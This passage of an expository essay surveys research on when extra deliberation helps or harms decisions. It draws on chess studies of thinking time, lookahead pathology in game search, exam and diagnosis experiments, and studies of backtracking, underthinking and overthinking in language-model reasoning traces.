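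The player's mistake is to compare a corrected estimate with an uncorrected one. More analysis of A and B can make this mistake more likely, since each problem it finds lowers the estimate that C has to beat. If first glances weren't biased, C would be worth 0.45, and playing it would be reasonable for someone with no time left. Whether a hasty switch is an error therefore depends on how much the player's estimates usually drop under analysis, and the analysis of A and B has just provided two examples.

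C may still be worth examining. Suppose analysis would show it to be worth 0.50 (with a chance of 0.4) or 0.25 (with a chance of 0.6), which averages 0.35. The player's choices are then:

| What the player does | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Plays C without analysis | 0.35 |
| Plays A | 0.40 |
| Analyzes C, then plays the better of A and C | 0.44, minus the cost of the analysis |

Analyzing C is the best plan if the analysis costs less than 0.04. If it costs more, playing A is best. Playing C without analyzing it is never best.

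Economists study a similar choice as the Pandora's box problem, in which each closed box holds a prize of unknown size and costs something to open. According to *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025), the solution gives each box a "fair-cap value", the level at which the expected winnings above it equal the cost of opening the box. If analyzing C costs 0.03, its fair-cap value is 0.425, because 0.4 × (0.50 − 0.425) = 0.03. The player should analyze C as long as the best move found so far is worth less than 0.425, which is true here because A is worth 0.40. However, the classic problem requires opening a box before taking its prize, so it doesn't allow Kotov's player to choose a move without analyzing it.

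These calculations require the decider to know roughly what closed boxes tend to contain. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* treats each answer a language model could generate as a box and tries to learn the distribution of prizes as answers are generated. But it notes that no single stopping policy can guarantee near-optimal results for every distribution. A stopping rule tuned on one kind of problem may therefore do badly on another.

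### How errors compound along a chain

So far, the only drawback of thinking has been the time it takes, but real deliberation can also introduce errors. If each step of an argument has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that every step is right is 61% for a 50-step argument (0.99 to the 50th power) and only 13% for a 200-step one.

This arithmetic makes long reasoning look hopeless because it leaves out error correction. If the reasoner fixes 90% of its errors, the effective error rate drops to 0.1% per step, and a chain of 200 steps is fully correct 82% of the time. An error in an abandoned approach or a redundant check may not matter at all. R1-Zero got better at mathematics while its traces grew longer, so its errors can't have been compounding uncorrected in this way.

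Repairing steps can also increase the number of errors, through the same base-rate effect that can make an accurate model less accurate when it revises its answers. If 99% of steps are right, a check that fixes 90% of the wrong steps but spoils 1% of the right ones raises the error rate slightly, from 1% to 1.09%.

Compounding error explains why a conclusion that depends on 200 steps deserves less trust than one that depends on 50, but it doesn't by itself explain why a model would lose a right answer it already had. That happens only if the model replaces the answer with the result of later, less reliable reasoning without detecting that it is less reliable.

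### When looking further ahead makes a program play worse

Game programs commonly use minimax, which looks some number of moves ahead, scores the positions it reaches with a rough formula, and works backward on the assumption that each side will choose the move that is best for itself. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) recount in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* how, around 1980, Beal, Nau and Pearl found artificial games in which searching deeper led to worse decisions, although people had generally expected deeper searches to give better moves. The phenomenon is now called lookahead pathology, or game-tree pathology.

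A small calculation shows how this can happen. Imagine a game with two moves in every position, where a player in a winning position always has exactly one winning move and one losing move. The program's formula misjudges 10% of positions at random. In a lost position both moves lose, and the program sees this only if it judges both resulting positions correctly, which happens 81% of the time. Looking one level ahead has therefore raised its error rate on lost positions from 10% to 19%. Repeating the calculation for further levels gives:

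| Levels of lookahead | Won positions misjudged | Lost positions misjudged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 9% | 19% |
| 2 | 17% | 17% |
| 3 | 14% | 32% |
| 4 | 27% | 26% |

At each level, minimax search picks the highest or lowest of several noisy scores, which tends to select those with the largest errors. *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) summarizes the early finding that minimax "actually amplifies the error" in the program's evaluations.

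The result depends heavily on the game. In a game where every move from a won position also wins, the program misjudges a won position only if it gets both moves wrong. The same 10% error rate then falls to between 2% and 4% after two levels. In *When is it better not to look ahead?*, Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) looked for the factors that matter most. According to Nguyen and Ramanujan's summary of that paper, three conditions make the pathology worse: many moves to choose from, neighboring positions with dissimilar values, and a scoring formula with only a few possible values.

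In real chess, deeper search usually improves play. *Research Re* (2024), a work on game-tree search, cites several studies that found a strong link between the two. The usual explanation is that neighboring chess positions resemble each other. A player who is a rook ahead will probably still be ahead a few moves later, so the scores in one part of the tree tend to agree. Another proposed explanation is that the early analyses modeled evaluation errors unrealistically. However, Nau and colleagues found pathological situations, in which deeper search leads to worse decisions, in two chess endgames.

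Nguyen and Ramanujan cast doubt on the usual explanation. They built artificial games in which they could set the share of alternative moves that turn a win into a loss. When every alternative was such a blunder, more search made decisions worse in every setting they tested. When half were blunders, the problem almost disappeared. They then analyzed real chess positions with a strong engine and found that in about 40–50% of them, more than nine in ten alternatives changed which side was winning. One might therefore expect more search to often make decisions worse in chess, but their measure probably overstates the share of blunders because it ignores draws and counts a move from a slightly better position to a slightly worse one as a lost game.

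Their experiments also show that better evaluations don't always help. They mainly studied Monte Carlo tree search, which averages the scores of the positions it explores below each move. Suppose again that there are two moves in every position and that every mistake is fatal. The share of won positions just below a winning move is very different from the share just below a losing one, but the difference halves with each further level and is only about 0.2 percentage points ten levels down. A program that explores broadly enough averages mostly deep positions, so the two moves get nearly the same average score even if it scores every position perfectly. In some of these games, the program chose well after examining 100 positions and worse after examining 10,000.

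A reasoning model doesn't usually search a game tree, and most of its problems have no opponent, so a closer comparison may be pathfinding, where a program plans a route. *Thinking Too Much* describes the pathology as a practical problem in pathfinding. The conditions at least suggest where to look for something similar in models. Longer search should be safest when a model can check each result exactly, for example by running a program on test cases. It should be riskier when the model compares many lines of reasoning with only a rough sense of which looks right, and when one bad step ruins a line.

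## How human experts fail when they calculate for a long time

Chess players leave better records of their deliberation than almost anyone else. The clock shows how long a player thought about each move, and chess programs now play so much better than humans that researchers can use them to grade the move. But the records don't include the player's thinking. A player who spent twenty minutes on a move may have calculated one line deeply or gone over the same few lines repeatedly.

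### Professionals' slower moves are worse

*Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2026) examined more than 215,000 moves from about 3,600 chess tournament games. Every player had an Elo rating of at least 2,500, which is roughly grandmaster level. The researchers left out each player's first 15 moves because professionals often play these from memory. They counted each later move as a success only if it matched the best move found by the chess engine Stockfish 17, searching to a depth of 22 moves.

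An earlier, 2022 version of Sunde and colleagues' study used 80,359 moves from 1,592 games, all in the slow classical format. Players spent an average of 2.7 minutes on a move and matched the engine's choice 56.5% of the time.

The researchers compared moves by the same player in the same game, so the result can't simply reflect that some players are slower or weaker than others. They also held constant the move number and which side stood better. They then added controls for the time left on the clock and two measures of difficulty: complexity, measured by how many positions the engine had to search to reach its set depth, and how much better the best move was than the second best.

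| Format | Typical time per player | Extra time spent on a move | Drop in chance of best move | Drop with difficulty and time left held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 2 hours or more | 1 minute | 2.3 points | 1.8 points |
| Rapid | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 10 seconds | 2.2 points | 1.8 points |
| Blitz | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 1 second | 1.1 points | 0.9 points |

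At 1.8 points per minute, a ten-minute move in a classical game was about 13 percentage points less likely to be the best move than one that took an average amount of time. The researchers also sorted the moves in each format into ten equal groups by speed. In all three formats, the chance of playing the best move fell fairly steadily, and by similar amounts, from the fastest group to the slowest. A few instant, obvious moves therefore can't explain the pattern. The pattern also didn't vary noticeably with the player's strength, though everyone in the sample was very strong.

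Difficulty mattered too. In the 2022 version, players were about 13 points more likely to find the best move when it was a full pawn better than the next one than when the two were equal. (Engines measure advantages in pawns, so one pawn is the value of having an extra pawn on the board.)

### Did the thinking spoil the moves, or were the positions harder?

In *Complex decisions* (2026), a press release from LMU, Sunde's university, Sunde says that if measurable difficulty stays the same, "somebody who thinks for longer will make worse decisions". The study compared moves by the same person, so this is not a claim about slow and fast thinkers. The quote also sounds as if the extra thinking causes the worse decision, but the paper is more careful. In it, Sunde and colleagues suggest that players think longer when a position feels harder to them, and that their measures capture only part of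 this difficulty.

The paper's interpretation is more plausible. Adding the measures of difficulty and time pressure shrank the drop by roughly a fifth in each format, and those measures are crude. For example, the number of positions an engine has to search doesn't account for whether the player has seen a similar position before. A player who has will probably move quickly and well. Better measures might shrink the drop much further, but nobody can tell from these data whether it would disappear.

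Small differences in difficulty can have large effects on how often players err. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, studied chess endgames with at most six pieces, which computers have solved. They defined a blunder as a move that turns a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. Amateurs blundered more often when more of the legal moves were blunders, and a rise of 20 percentage points in that share outweighed a 600-point advantage in rating. For comparison, a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about 91%.

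Some of these endgames came up thousands of times in online games with three minutes per player, so Anderson and colleagues could compare different players in the same position. Players who took longer still blundered more often. The difficulty of the position itself can't explain this, but differences in what the players knew might, since one player may know how to win that endgame while another has to work it out during the game.

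Sunde and colleagues also tried Maia, a program that learned from human games to predict a person's move without searching ahead. Slow moves were worse by a larger margin in positions where the natural human move was also the best one. Data on clock times and moves can't distinguish between two possible explanations. Players may have seen the right move and then talked themselves out of it, which would be harmful overthinking. Or they may have overlooked the natural move, thought for a long time because nothing looked good, and then played something worse.

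They also found that long thought went with an even larger drop in performance in complex positions and in positions where the best moves were close in value. They take this as a sign that calculation helps little there and that intuition matters more. This finding is less secure, because in the 2022 version both interactions changed sign when they graded moves by the size of the error instead of by whether the player found the best move. Salant and Spenkuch (2022), in *Complexity and Choice*, used hundreds of millions of chess moves and found that both skill and time reduce the harm that complexity does.

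### What happens when players get more or less time

Deadlines are a better test than voluntary thinking time because they can shorten a player's thinking in any position. If long thinking itself made moves worse, players should play better when rushed.

*Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) compared games by 20 grandmasters who played both a standard and a blitz tournament at Wijk aan Zee. Players had about three minutes a move in the standard games and 7.5 seconds in blitz. Against the same opponents, they made moves that a chess engine could improve on 20% of the time in standard games and 27% of the time in blitz. The average size of these errors rose from 0.98 pawns in standard games to 1.45 in blitz. Eighteen of the 20 players did worse in blitz on a combined measure of the number and size of their errors.

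They also examined 11 world championship matches between seven players who all held the title at some point. Each player had 150 minutes for the first 40 moves and then got another hour. In most stages of the game after the opening, moves that took less than a minute had a lower average error than slower ones. But in the last five moves before the deadline, the fast moves were worse. After players got the extra hour, they slowed down and their errors fell.

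When champions chose to move quickly, the move was usually easy to find, but when the clock forced them to hurry, their moves got worse. The recovery after move 40 is weaker evidence than it looks, because some games end before then and the remaining positions may be easier. But the reversal just before the deadline is hard to explain if slow thinking itself causes worse moves.

Earlier work also found benefits from extra time. Vidulich and Tsang report that Chabris and Hearst (2003) compared grandmasters' games at different speeds and found more and larger blunders in rapid games than in standard ones. Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, disputed Chabris and Hearst's conclusions about the roles of calculation and pattern recognition. Their disagreement is about what makes experts good, so it bears less directly on whether extra time improves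 experts' moves.

An experiment by Moxley and colleagues (2012), also described by Vidulich and Tsang, is the closest human counterpart to forcing a model to answer partway through its trace. Chess players had five minutes per position to find the best move while thinking aloud. The researchers used a computer to grade the first move each player mentioned and their final choice. The final moves were better on average, especially in difficult positions, for both the stronger group (mean rating 2,194) and the weaker group (mean rating 1,836).

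The stronger players chose their first idea 73% of the time in easy positions but only 22% of the time in difficult ones, where changing their minds helped most. The first move a player mentions isn't always the one they would have played if stopped at that point, so the experiment may overstate the gain from further thought. Even if moves improved on average, players may sometimes have dropped a good first idea for a bad one.

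Together, these results make it very unlikely that thinking usually makes experts' moves worse, but they don't show whether it does harm late in a very long think. The experiments compare seconds of thought with minutes, whereas Kotov's player thinks for half an hour. Researchers could test for late harm by stopping grandmasters after ten minutes, recording the move they would play, and letting them think for another ten, but none of these studies did that.

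### Whether players spend their time well

If players knew when thinking would help, they would spend more time on positions where quick moves tend to be wrong. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, using about 12.5 million games from Lichess. For each position, they had the chess engine Stockfish choose one move after the shallowest possible search and another after a search 15 levels deep. They used the deep search to estimate how much better the second move was. This difference measures the estimated value of the extra computation, which is zero if both searches choose the same move.

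In one of their examples, the shallow search suggests taking a pawn with the queen. The deep search finds that this lets the opponent sacrifice a rook and force checkmate, so it suggests offering a queen exchange instead.

Players thought longer where the deep search was more beneficial. When the benefit rose from zero to a gain of 0.4, on a scale where 0 is a certain loss and 1 is a certain win, average thinking time rose by about 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games and by 0.67 seconds in one-minute games. Stronger players matched their thinking time to the benefit more closely, though the difference was modest.

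Players can't know the result of a calculation before they do it, so Russek and colleagues also estimated how much a player could *expect* to gain from calculating, given how uncertain the value of each move was. This estimate predicted thinking times better. It did so even in positions where the deep search confirmed the shallow search's choice, so a player may have had good reason to think for a long time and then play the first move that came to mind.

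A shallow engine search is an imperfect substitute for a human glance, but the link with playing strength held up when the researchers replaced it with a program that imitates weaker players. A more important limitation is that they measured where players spend their time, not whether they use it well. Their result is also compatible with Sunde and colleagues' result, because if players think longest where first impressions are misleading, their slow moves will often be wrong even though the thinking helps.

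Players also spend time where it gains them little. In the 2022 data, they took about 34 seconds longer on average when the two best moves were equal than when one was a pawn better. Drift-diffusion theory predicts longer thought when options are nearly equal, but players may need that half-minute later in the game.

Howard (2023), in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, asked whether chess players spend the right amount of time on each move. Using millions of Lichess moves from games with between 15 seconds and 15 minutes per player, Howard compared how much a little more thinking improved a move with how much the lost time hurt the player's chances later. Directly comparing fast and slow moves gave a biased answer because players take longer over harder ones. Howard therefore compared similar moves in games with different time limits, and found that extra time did improve moves.

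The strongest chess players showed no detectable imbalance in how they used their time. Weaker players thought for too long, as did players in general when they were already short of time. Lichess beeps and changes the clock's color when time runs low, and after this warning players moved faster and made larger mistakes on average. Howard still considers this a better use of time, because the seconds saved for later were worth more than the accuracy lost.

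The weaker players' problem is therefore different from harmful overthinking. The extra seconds improved their current move but left too little time for later ones. This kind of failure is visible only over the whole game, not in a single decision.

### What can go wrong during a long calculation

Experiments on other questions suggest several reasons a player could think for a long time without making progress. One is that the player keeps attending to the first idea. In *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) gave strong chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate, a famous pattern that took five moves and a less familiar one that took only three. The players found the famous one, said they were looking for something better, and mostly failed to find it. In a nearly identical position where the famous pattern didn't work, they could find the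 shorter solution.

The researchers also tracked the players' eyes. After finding the familiar solution, players kept looking at the squares involved in it, even though they believed they were searching the whole board. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect. It could explain how a player spends half an hour on two moves without noticing a third. More time wouldn't help much, because the player would spend it looking at the same part of the board.

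Expert knowledge may sometimes cause errors. Anderson and colleagues found several common endgame positions in which stronger amateurs blundered more often than weaker ones, and deliberate risk-taking didn't seem to explain it. One possible explanation is the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar pattern keeps a player from seeing a better move, but the study didn't test this.

People also tend to give up on a line of play that starts badly, which Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) call pruning. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, they had volunteers plan short sequences of moves through six linked states, gaining or losing money at each move. Participants tended to stop considering what came after a large loss, even when later gains would have made up for it.

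Pruning usually saves effort, since most lines that start with a disaster really are bad. In chess, though, it could cause a player to miss a sound sacrifice, such as giving up a pawn for an attack. Kotov's player rejects the rook move each time because it leaves a pawn undefended. If the player stops calculating once the pawn is lost, they will reach the same verdict every time they reconsider the move. But the volunteers were not chess experts and their task was far simpler than chess, so applying the finding to chess is a guess.

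Fatigue is another possible cause, and the usual explanations of Kotov syndrome mention it. In *Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Impact of Daylong Cognitive Work on Economic Decisions*, Blain, Hollard and Pessiglione (2016) had people do demanding memory and attention tasks for more than six hours and occasionally choose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger one later. As the day went on, they chose the smaller, sooner sum more often. People who did easier versions of the tasks did not.

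Wiehler, Branzoli and colleagues (2022), in *A Neuro-metabolic Account of Why Daylong Cognitive Work Alters the Control of Economic Decisions*, found a similar shift toward rewards that came quickly or took little effort. They also measured more glutamate, a chemical that nerve cells use to signal, in part of the prefrontal cortex after a day of hard mental work. They suggest that this buildup makes mental control harder to exert, but finding both changes together doesn't prove that one causes the other.

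These experiments apply much better to the end of a long tournament game than to a single half-hour think. They also measured impatience about rewards, and no participant had to choose between analyzing a move further and playing it unexamined, though a tired player may well want the decision to be over.

### Changed answers on exams and slow diagnoses

People who change an answer are more likely to correct it than to spoil it, at least when they choose which answers to change. Kruger, Wirtz and Miller (2005), in *Counterfactual Thinking and the First Instinct Fallacy*, looked for eraser marks on 1,561 psychology exams. About 51% of the changes went from wrong to right, 25% from right to wrong, and the rest from one wrong answer to another. Yet most students believed that a first answer is usually best. The researchers attribute this belief partly to regret, because switching away from a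 right answer feels worse and is easier to remember than keeping a wrong one.

The two-to-one ratio means that students' ordinary changes of mind were worth making on average, just as the players in Moxley's experiment usually gained from moving beyond their first idea. It doesn't mean that students would gain by reconsidering every answer. They presumably changed the ones they had a specific reason to doubt, and some changes may have corrected a misread question or a mismarked answer. Rethinking answers they felt sure of might have lowered their scores, through the same base-rate effect that can make an accurate model worse.

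In medicine, too, results differ depending on whether people set their own pace or researchers influence it. In *The Relationship Between Response Time and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Sherbino et al., 2012), trainee doctors diagnosed written cases on a computer, and quicker diagnoses were more accurate. As in chess, this could be simply because doctors recognize easy cases quickly.

*The Etiology of Diagnostic Errors* (Norman, Sherbino and colleagues, 2014) compared trainees told to work quickly with trainees told to be careful and thorough. The careful group spent about 89 seconds on each case and the quick group about 69, yet both got roughly 45% of the diagnoses right. The difference in time was small, and rereading a written case gives a doctor no new information, whereas a chess player can keep calculating new positions. The result still weakens the argument for simply telling people to think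 harder, since doctors who lack the relevant knowledge may gain little from more reflection.

### How much of Kotov's pattern researchers have measured

None of these studies measured Kotov's full sequence, from the long analysis to the unexamined move. The large chess databases record how long each move took and how good it was, but not which moves the player considered. Researchers therefore can't tell from them whether a player who calculated for a long time chose the move carefully or suddenly switched to a new one.

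Researchers have observed parts of the sequence. In a study published in 1946, the psychologist Adriaan de Groot had chess masters think aloud and found that they often return to a move they have already considered. They usually look deeper or try a new idea when they do, so returning to a move can be productive. Bilalić and colleagues showed how a player can stay with one idea while believing they are looking elsewhere. The evidence for the last stage, the sudden unexamined choice, comes mainly from players' own descriptions.

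Vidulich and Tsang grouped champions' moves in world championship games by thinking time. The 1,250 moves that took ten minutes or more contained errors more often than those in any faster group, but their errors were the smallest on average. Moves made in under a minute had few errors, but large ones. This is indirect evidence that long thinks at this level don't often end in a wild guess, since wild guesses would probably produce many large blunders.

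Kotov's pattern is therefore probably uncommon among world champions, but an average over 1,250 moves could easily hide a handful of cases. A hasty move may also do little immediate damage, like the "safe" bishop move in Kotov's second example. And Kotov was speaking to strong amateurs, who may be more prone to the failure than champions.

Researchers could measure the pattern directly with think-aloud recordings. They would look for cases in which a player discusses two or three moves for several minutes, then plays a different move seconds after first mentioning it, without calculating what follows. They would also need to count how often the same players make unexamined moves after a short think. Otherwise they might blame long analysis for a habit the players have anyway.

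## Backtracking and switching between lines of thought

A reasoning trace, unlike the record of a chess game, shows which approaches a model tried, when it dropped them and whether it came back to them. Researchers can therefore directly study the kind of switching Kotov describes in the middle of his story, where the player keeps returning to the same two moves without settling on either.

*How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) formally defines backtracking as a move from state sᵢ in a sequence of reasoning states s₀, s₁, …, sᵢ to an earlier state sⱼ, where j < i. For example, a model backtracks when it goes back to correct an arithmetic slip and continues with the same method. Switching means leaving one line of thought for another before working out the first. A model does both when it returns to the start of a problem to try a second method before finishing the first.

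Neither backtracking nor switching is a fault in itself. Training even encourages models to go back and repair faulty steps. Going back makes sense if the model has found an error or learned something new, and switching makes sense if the current line of thought can't succeed or another is likely to succeed much sooner.

### A short example

Suppose a model has to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 4 or by 6, but not by both. This invented trace contains a useful return, a needless re-check and a premature switch:

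| Step | What the model writes | Kind of move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6, which makes 41. | Step forward |
| 2 | The numbers divisible by both are the multiples of 24, and there are 4 of them. | Step forward, with an error |
| 3 | Wait, 12 is 3 × 4 and 2 × 6, so it is divisible by both, but it isn't a multiple of 24. I need the multiples of 12, and there are 8. | Useful return |
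| 4 | Wait, let me double-check 12. It is 3 × 4 and 2 × 6, so yes. | Needless re-check |
| 5 | Alternatively, I could look at the remainders after dividing by 12. | Premature switch |

At step 5 the model was one subtraction away from the answer. The total of 41 counts each of the 8 shared numbers twice, so the answer is 41 − 16 = 25. The remainder method also gives 25, so switching to it uses more tokens but still leads to the correct answer, unless the model makes a new mistake or runs out of budget.

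"Wait" can introduce a useful step or a useless one, so counting such words is a poor way to find bad reasoning. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) counts a return only if the model admits an error or deliberately changes course, and excludes comparisons between two valid options. In *ARBOR*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) call a switch justified if the model has already ruled out the line of thought it is leaving, and premature if that line could still succeed. That standard is a little too strict, because a plan to check all 100 numbers one by one could succeed, but a model would be right to drop it for a faster method.

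### How researchers measured underthinking

*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "underthinking" for giving up promising lines of reasoning too early. The paper mainly studied two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview, on competition mathematics and GPQA Diamond. Another language model divided each response into "thoughts" wherever the reasoning really changed direction.

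Wrong responses were 225% longer than right ones on average and contained 418% more switches. But the models also switched more on harder problems, so this gap doesn't show that switching did harm. Because a model might switch often when it can't solve the problem, Wang and colleagues tested whether the abandoned thoughts could have led to the right answer. They gave the problem, the thought and the correct answer to two smaller models trained on R1's outputs, and had each rate its confidence that the thought could lead to a solution. They counted a thought as correct if either model gave it the highest rating.

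By this measure, over 70% of wrong responses contained at least one correct thought. That figure is probably too high. In a test on 55 thoughts that had ended in wrong answers, the method labeled 10 as correct. If such mistakes were independent, a response with six bad thoughts would have a 70% chance of containing at least one mislabeled as correct, and one example in the paper has 25 thoughts. The mistakes are surely not fully independent, but real underthinking could occur in far fewer than 70% of wrong responses.

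They also defined an underthinking score, which is the share of a wrong response that comes after its first correct thought:

score = 1 − (tokens up to the end of the first correct thought / all tokens)

In one example, the first thought was correct and ended after 411 tokens, but the model wrote 7,270 more and finally guessed. Its score is 1 − 411/7,681, or about 95%. A response without any correct thought scores zero. R1's wrong responses had average scores of 65% on the hardest problems of the MATH500 mathematics benchmark, 59% on GPQA Diamond and 37% on AIME 2024. Incorrect thoughts that were judged correct also inflate these scores.

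Better evidence comes from making it harder for the model to switch. For the first 600 tokens of each thought, their "thought switching penalty" (TIP) lowers the model's score for words such as "alternatively" by 3, which cuts the odds of choosing them to about a twentieth. They ran each problem 32 times with and without the penalty:

| Model and test | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Switching words per response |
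|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 38.3% | 44.1% | 16.1 → 13.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, GPQA Diamond | 57.6% | 59.1% | 21.1 → 7.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 61.4% | 64.1% | 8.2 → 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8% | 74.8% | 13.8 → 5.7 |

Accuracy rose in every case, so some of the switching did harm. But the penalty cut R1's use of switching words by more than half and raised its accuracy by only one percentage point. Most of its switches were probably harmless, or the penalty blocked about as many useful ones as bad ones. Telling R1 to finish every idea hardly reduced its switching, and its accuracy was slightly lower, at 72.4%.

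### Whether later models still switch too early

*SteadyThought* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same penalty on two later models. Average accuracy over four tests rose by 1.75 points for Qwen3-8B and by 0.05 points for Qwen3-32B, but Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 62.1% to 58.3%. Penalizing all switches therefore seems to help these models very little.

Peng and colleagues used a more selective method, which worked better. They found the points where a model changed direction and made it continue its previous thought to a final answer, almost entirely blocking words such as "wait" and "however". If that answer was right, they trained the model to prefer the uninterrupted continuation to the one with the switch. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy rose from 80.2% to 84.2% while its responses became about a third shorter, and Qwen3-32B gained 2.9 points with a fifth fewer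 tokens. So these models still abandon some lines of thought they could have finished.

Training a model to persist could also make it stick with wrong ideas. To test this, the researchers started Qwen3-8B on a wrong first thought and let it continue. It recovered 26.6% of the time after the training, compared with 23.5% before, so it hadn't lost the ability to abandon a wrong line of thought. Some of the improvement may come from practice on correct solutions. However, training the model only to imitate the correct continuations barely changed its accuracy, so contrasting them with the switches seems to matter.

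Li and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B logic puzzles, planning tasks and the 24 Game, in which a player combines numbers to make 24. They used a program, rather than a language model, to check whether a correct solution was still reachable from the lines of thought that Qwen3-8B abandoned. About half of the switches marked by words like "alternatively" left a line that could no longer succeed. Penalizing those words would therefore suppress good backtracking about as often as bad.

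They also found that the harm from leaving a workable line of thought was mostly wasted tokens. After such a switch, the model typically spent about a fifth of its trace elsewhere before returning, if it returned at all. Traces with these switches were hardly more likely to end in a wrong answer than other traces of the same length on the same task. Holding length constant could hide some harm, though, because a model that wastes tokens may run out of its token budget. The underthinking label is also uncertain, since human experts confirmed only 32% of the steps that ARBOR flagged as underthinking.

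The more harmful mistake was abandoning a complete, correct solution. Between a sixth and a third of the failed traces contained one, and most of those then ended with a wrong answer or ran out of budget. But in most traces where the model kept working after reaching a correct solution, it still finished with a correct answer.

There is less evidence on stronger models. *AhaPro* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 400 rebus puzzles, which represent a word or phrase with pictures or letters. It found that models lost a substantial part of the benefit of new insights because they didn't use them in later reasoning. This failure resembles underthinking, but the finding doesn't show how often switching between lines of thought caused it.

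### When a first guess conflicts with the reasoning

A model may also keep reconsidering an answer because it differs from the model's own quick guess. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) made the model answer each question 64 times without reasoning, then compared these guesses with its answer after normal reasoning. When asked how many times the letter "r" appears in "strawberry", for example, R1 tended to guess 2, worked out that the answer was 3, and then kept reconsidering it.

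Three models were tested on counting letters, logic puzzles and AIME 2024. In the half of the questions where the guesses were furthest from the final answer, traces were 21% to 43% longer than in the other half. Harder questions could produce both worse guesses and longer traces, but the models took about equally long to reach their first answer in both groups, so most of the extra length came after that answer.

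Dang and colleagues also ran two experiments to test causation, both on R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. In the first, they deleted the question from the context as soon as the model reached an answer, so that the question couldn't trigger the guess again. This cut the tokens written after the first answer by 31% to 53%. Accuracy fell slightly on letter counting but rose on the harder tests. On AIME 2025, for example, it rose from 11 to 14 of the 30 problems. The gains came largely from cases where the model had previously repeated the same text until it failed.

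However, deleting the question removes much more than the guess. The model can no longer check whether it misread a condition, so it has less to re-check, whether or not the guess prompts it to. The experiment shows that access to the question prolongs the reasoning, but not that the guess is responsible.

The second experiment tests the guess more directly. The researchers trained the model on 50 differently worded statements of either a right or a wrong answer to a letter-counting question, and then asked that question. Control models trained on statements about other questions:

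| Statements in training | Average length | Length in control | Accuracy | Accuracy in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 455 tokens | 356 tokens | 83.4% | 89.5% |
| Right answer | 412 tokens | 601 tokens | 76.6% | 67.0% |

Wrong statements made the reasoning 28% longer, and right ones made it 31% shorter. This is good evidence that a mistaken first impression causes extra reasoning, at least in one fairly small model on one simple task. The mistaken impression also lowered accuracy, so the extra reasoning didn't fully make up for it.

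On AIME 2024, R1's most common quick guess was right on only one of the 30 problems, and the other two models' guesses were never right. A conflict with such a poor guess is almost no reason to doubt a worked-out answer, so models that re-check an answer because of one are giving the guess too much weight. Re-checking would be sensible if the first guess were usually good.

### When the question has no answer

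Some questions can't be answered however often the model returns to them. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed a necessary number from each of 582 school mathematics problems. They then measured how much models wrote and how often they declined to answer or asked for the missing information:

| Model | Tokens, complete question | Tokens, incomplete question | Incomplete questions it recognized and declined |
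|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (not a reasoning model) | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

In 95.5% of its traces on incomplete questions, R1 expressed doubt that the question had an answer, on average at about the second step. It then reread the question, guessed what the user meant and tried out assumptions. It used "alternatively" 16.9 times per trace on these questions, compared with 1.7 times on complete ones. Reasoning models also express doubt about questions they can answer, so some of this doubt may be habitual.

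This is the clearest case of a model going back without learning anything, since rereading the question can't supply the missing number. Fan and colleagues blame training that doesn't limit length well enough. Another likely reason is that R1 was trained on questions with known answers, so it could never earn a reward by declining to answer. The weakness isn't inherent in reasoning models, since o1 declined more often than GPT-4o. These early models may also not be representative of current ones.

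### Whether backtracking predicts errors or repairs them

*Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that correct traces contained fewer backtracks than incorrect ones in every model and on every test, though the backtracks in correct traces were usually longer. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that changes of direction in the middle of a trace were rare and generally went with lower accuracy.

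However, *The Illusion of Insight* also found that accuracy rose when researchers triggered such a change in direction, especially when the model was uncertain. A model tends to change direction by itself when its reasoning is already going wrong, so low accuracy after these changes doesn't prove that they caused it.

In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label the behaviors in 15,282 traces from 15 models. For each behavior, they calculated the "lift", the accuracy of traces with the behavior minus the accuracy of traces without it. Self-correction, which they define as revising an earlier step or claim, had a lift of 12 percentage points in text models and 20 in models that also process images. Expressing uncertainty had lifts of −14 and −16 points, respectively.

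Those figures mix easy and hard questions, so Nyandwi and colleagues also had Qwen3-4B answer each of 250 mathematics problems eight times. On the same problem, traces with self-correction were right 27 percentage points more often than traces without it, while expressing uncertainty made almost no difference. Among traces that contained a reasoning failure, self-correction was associated with a 39-point higher chance of a correct answer.

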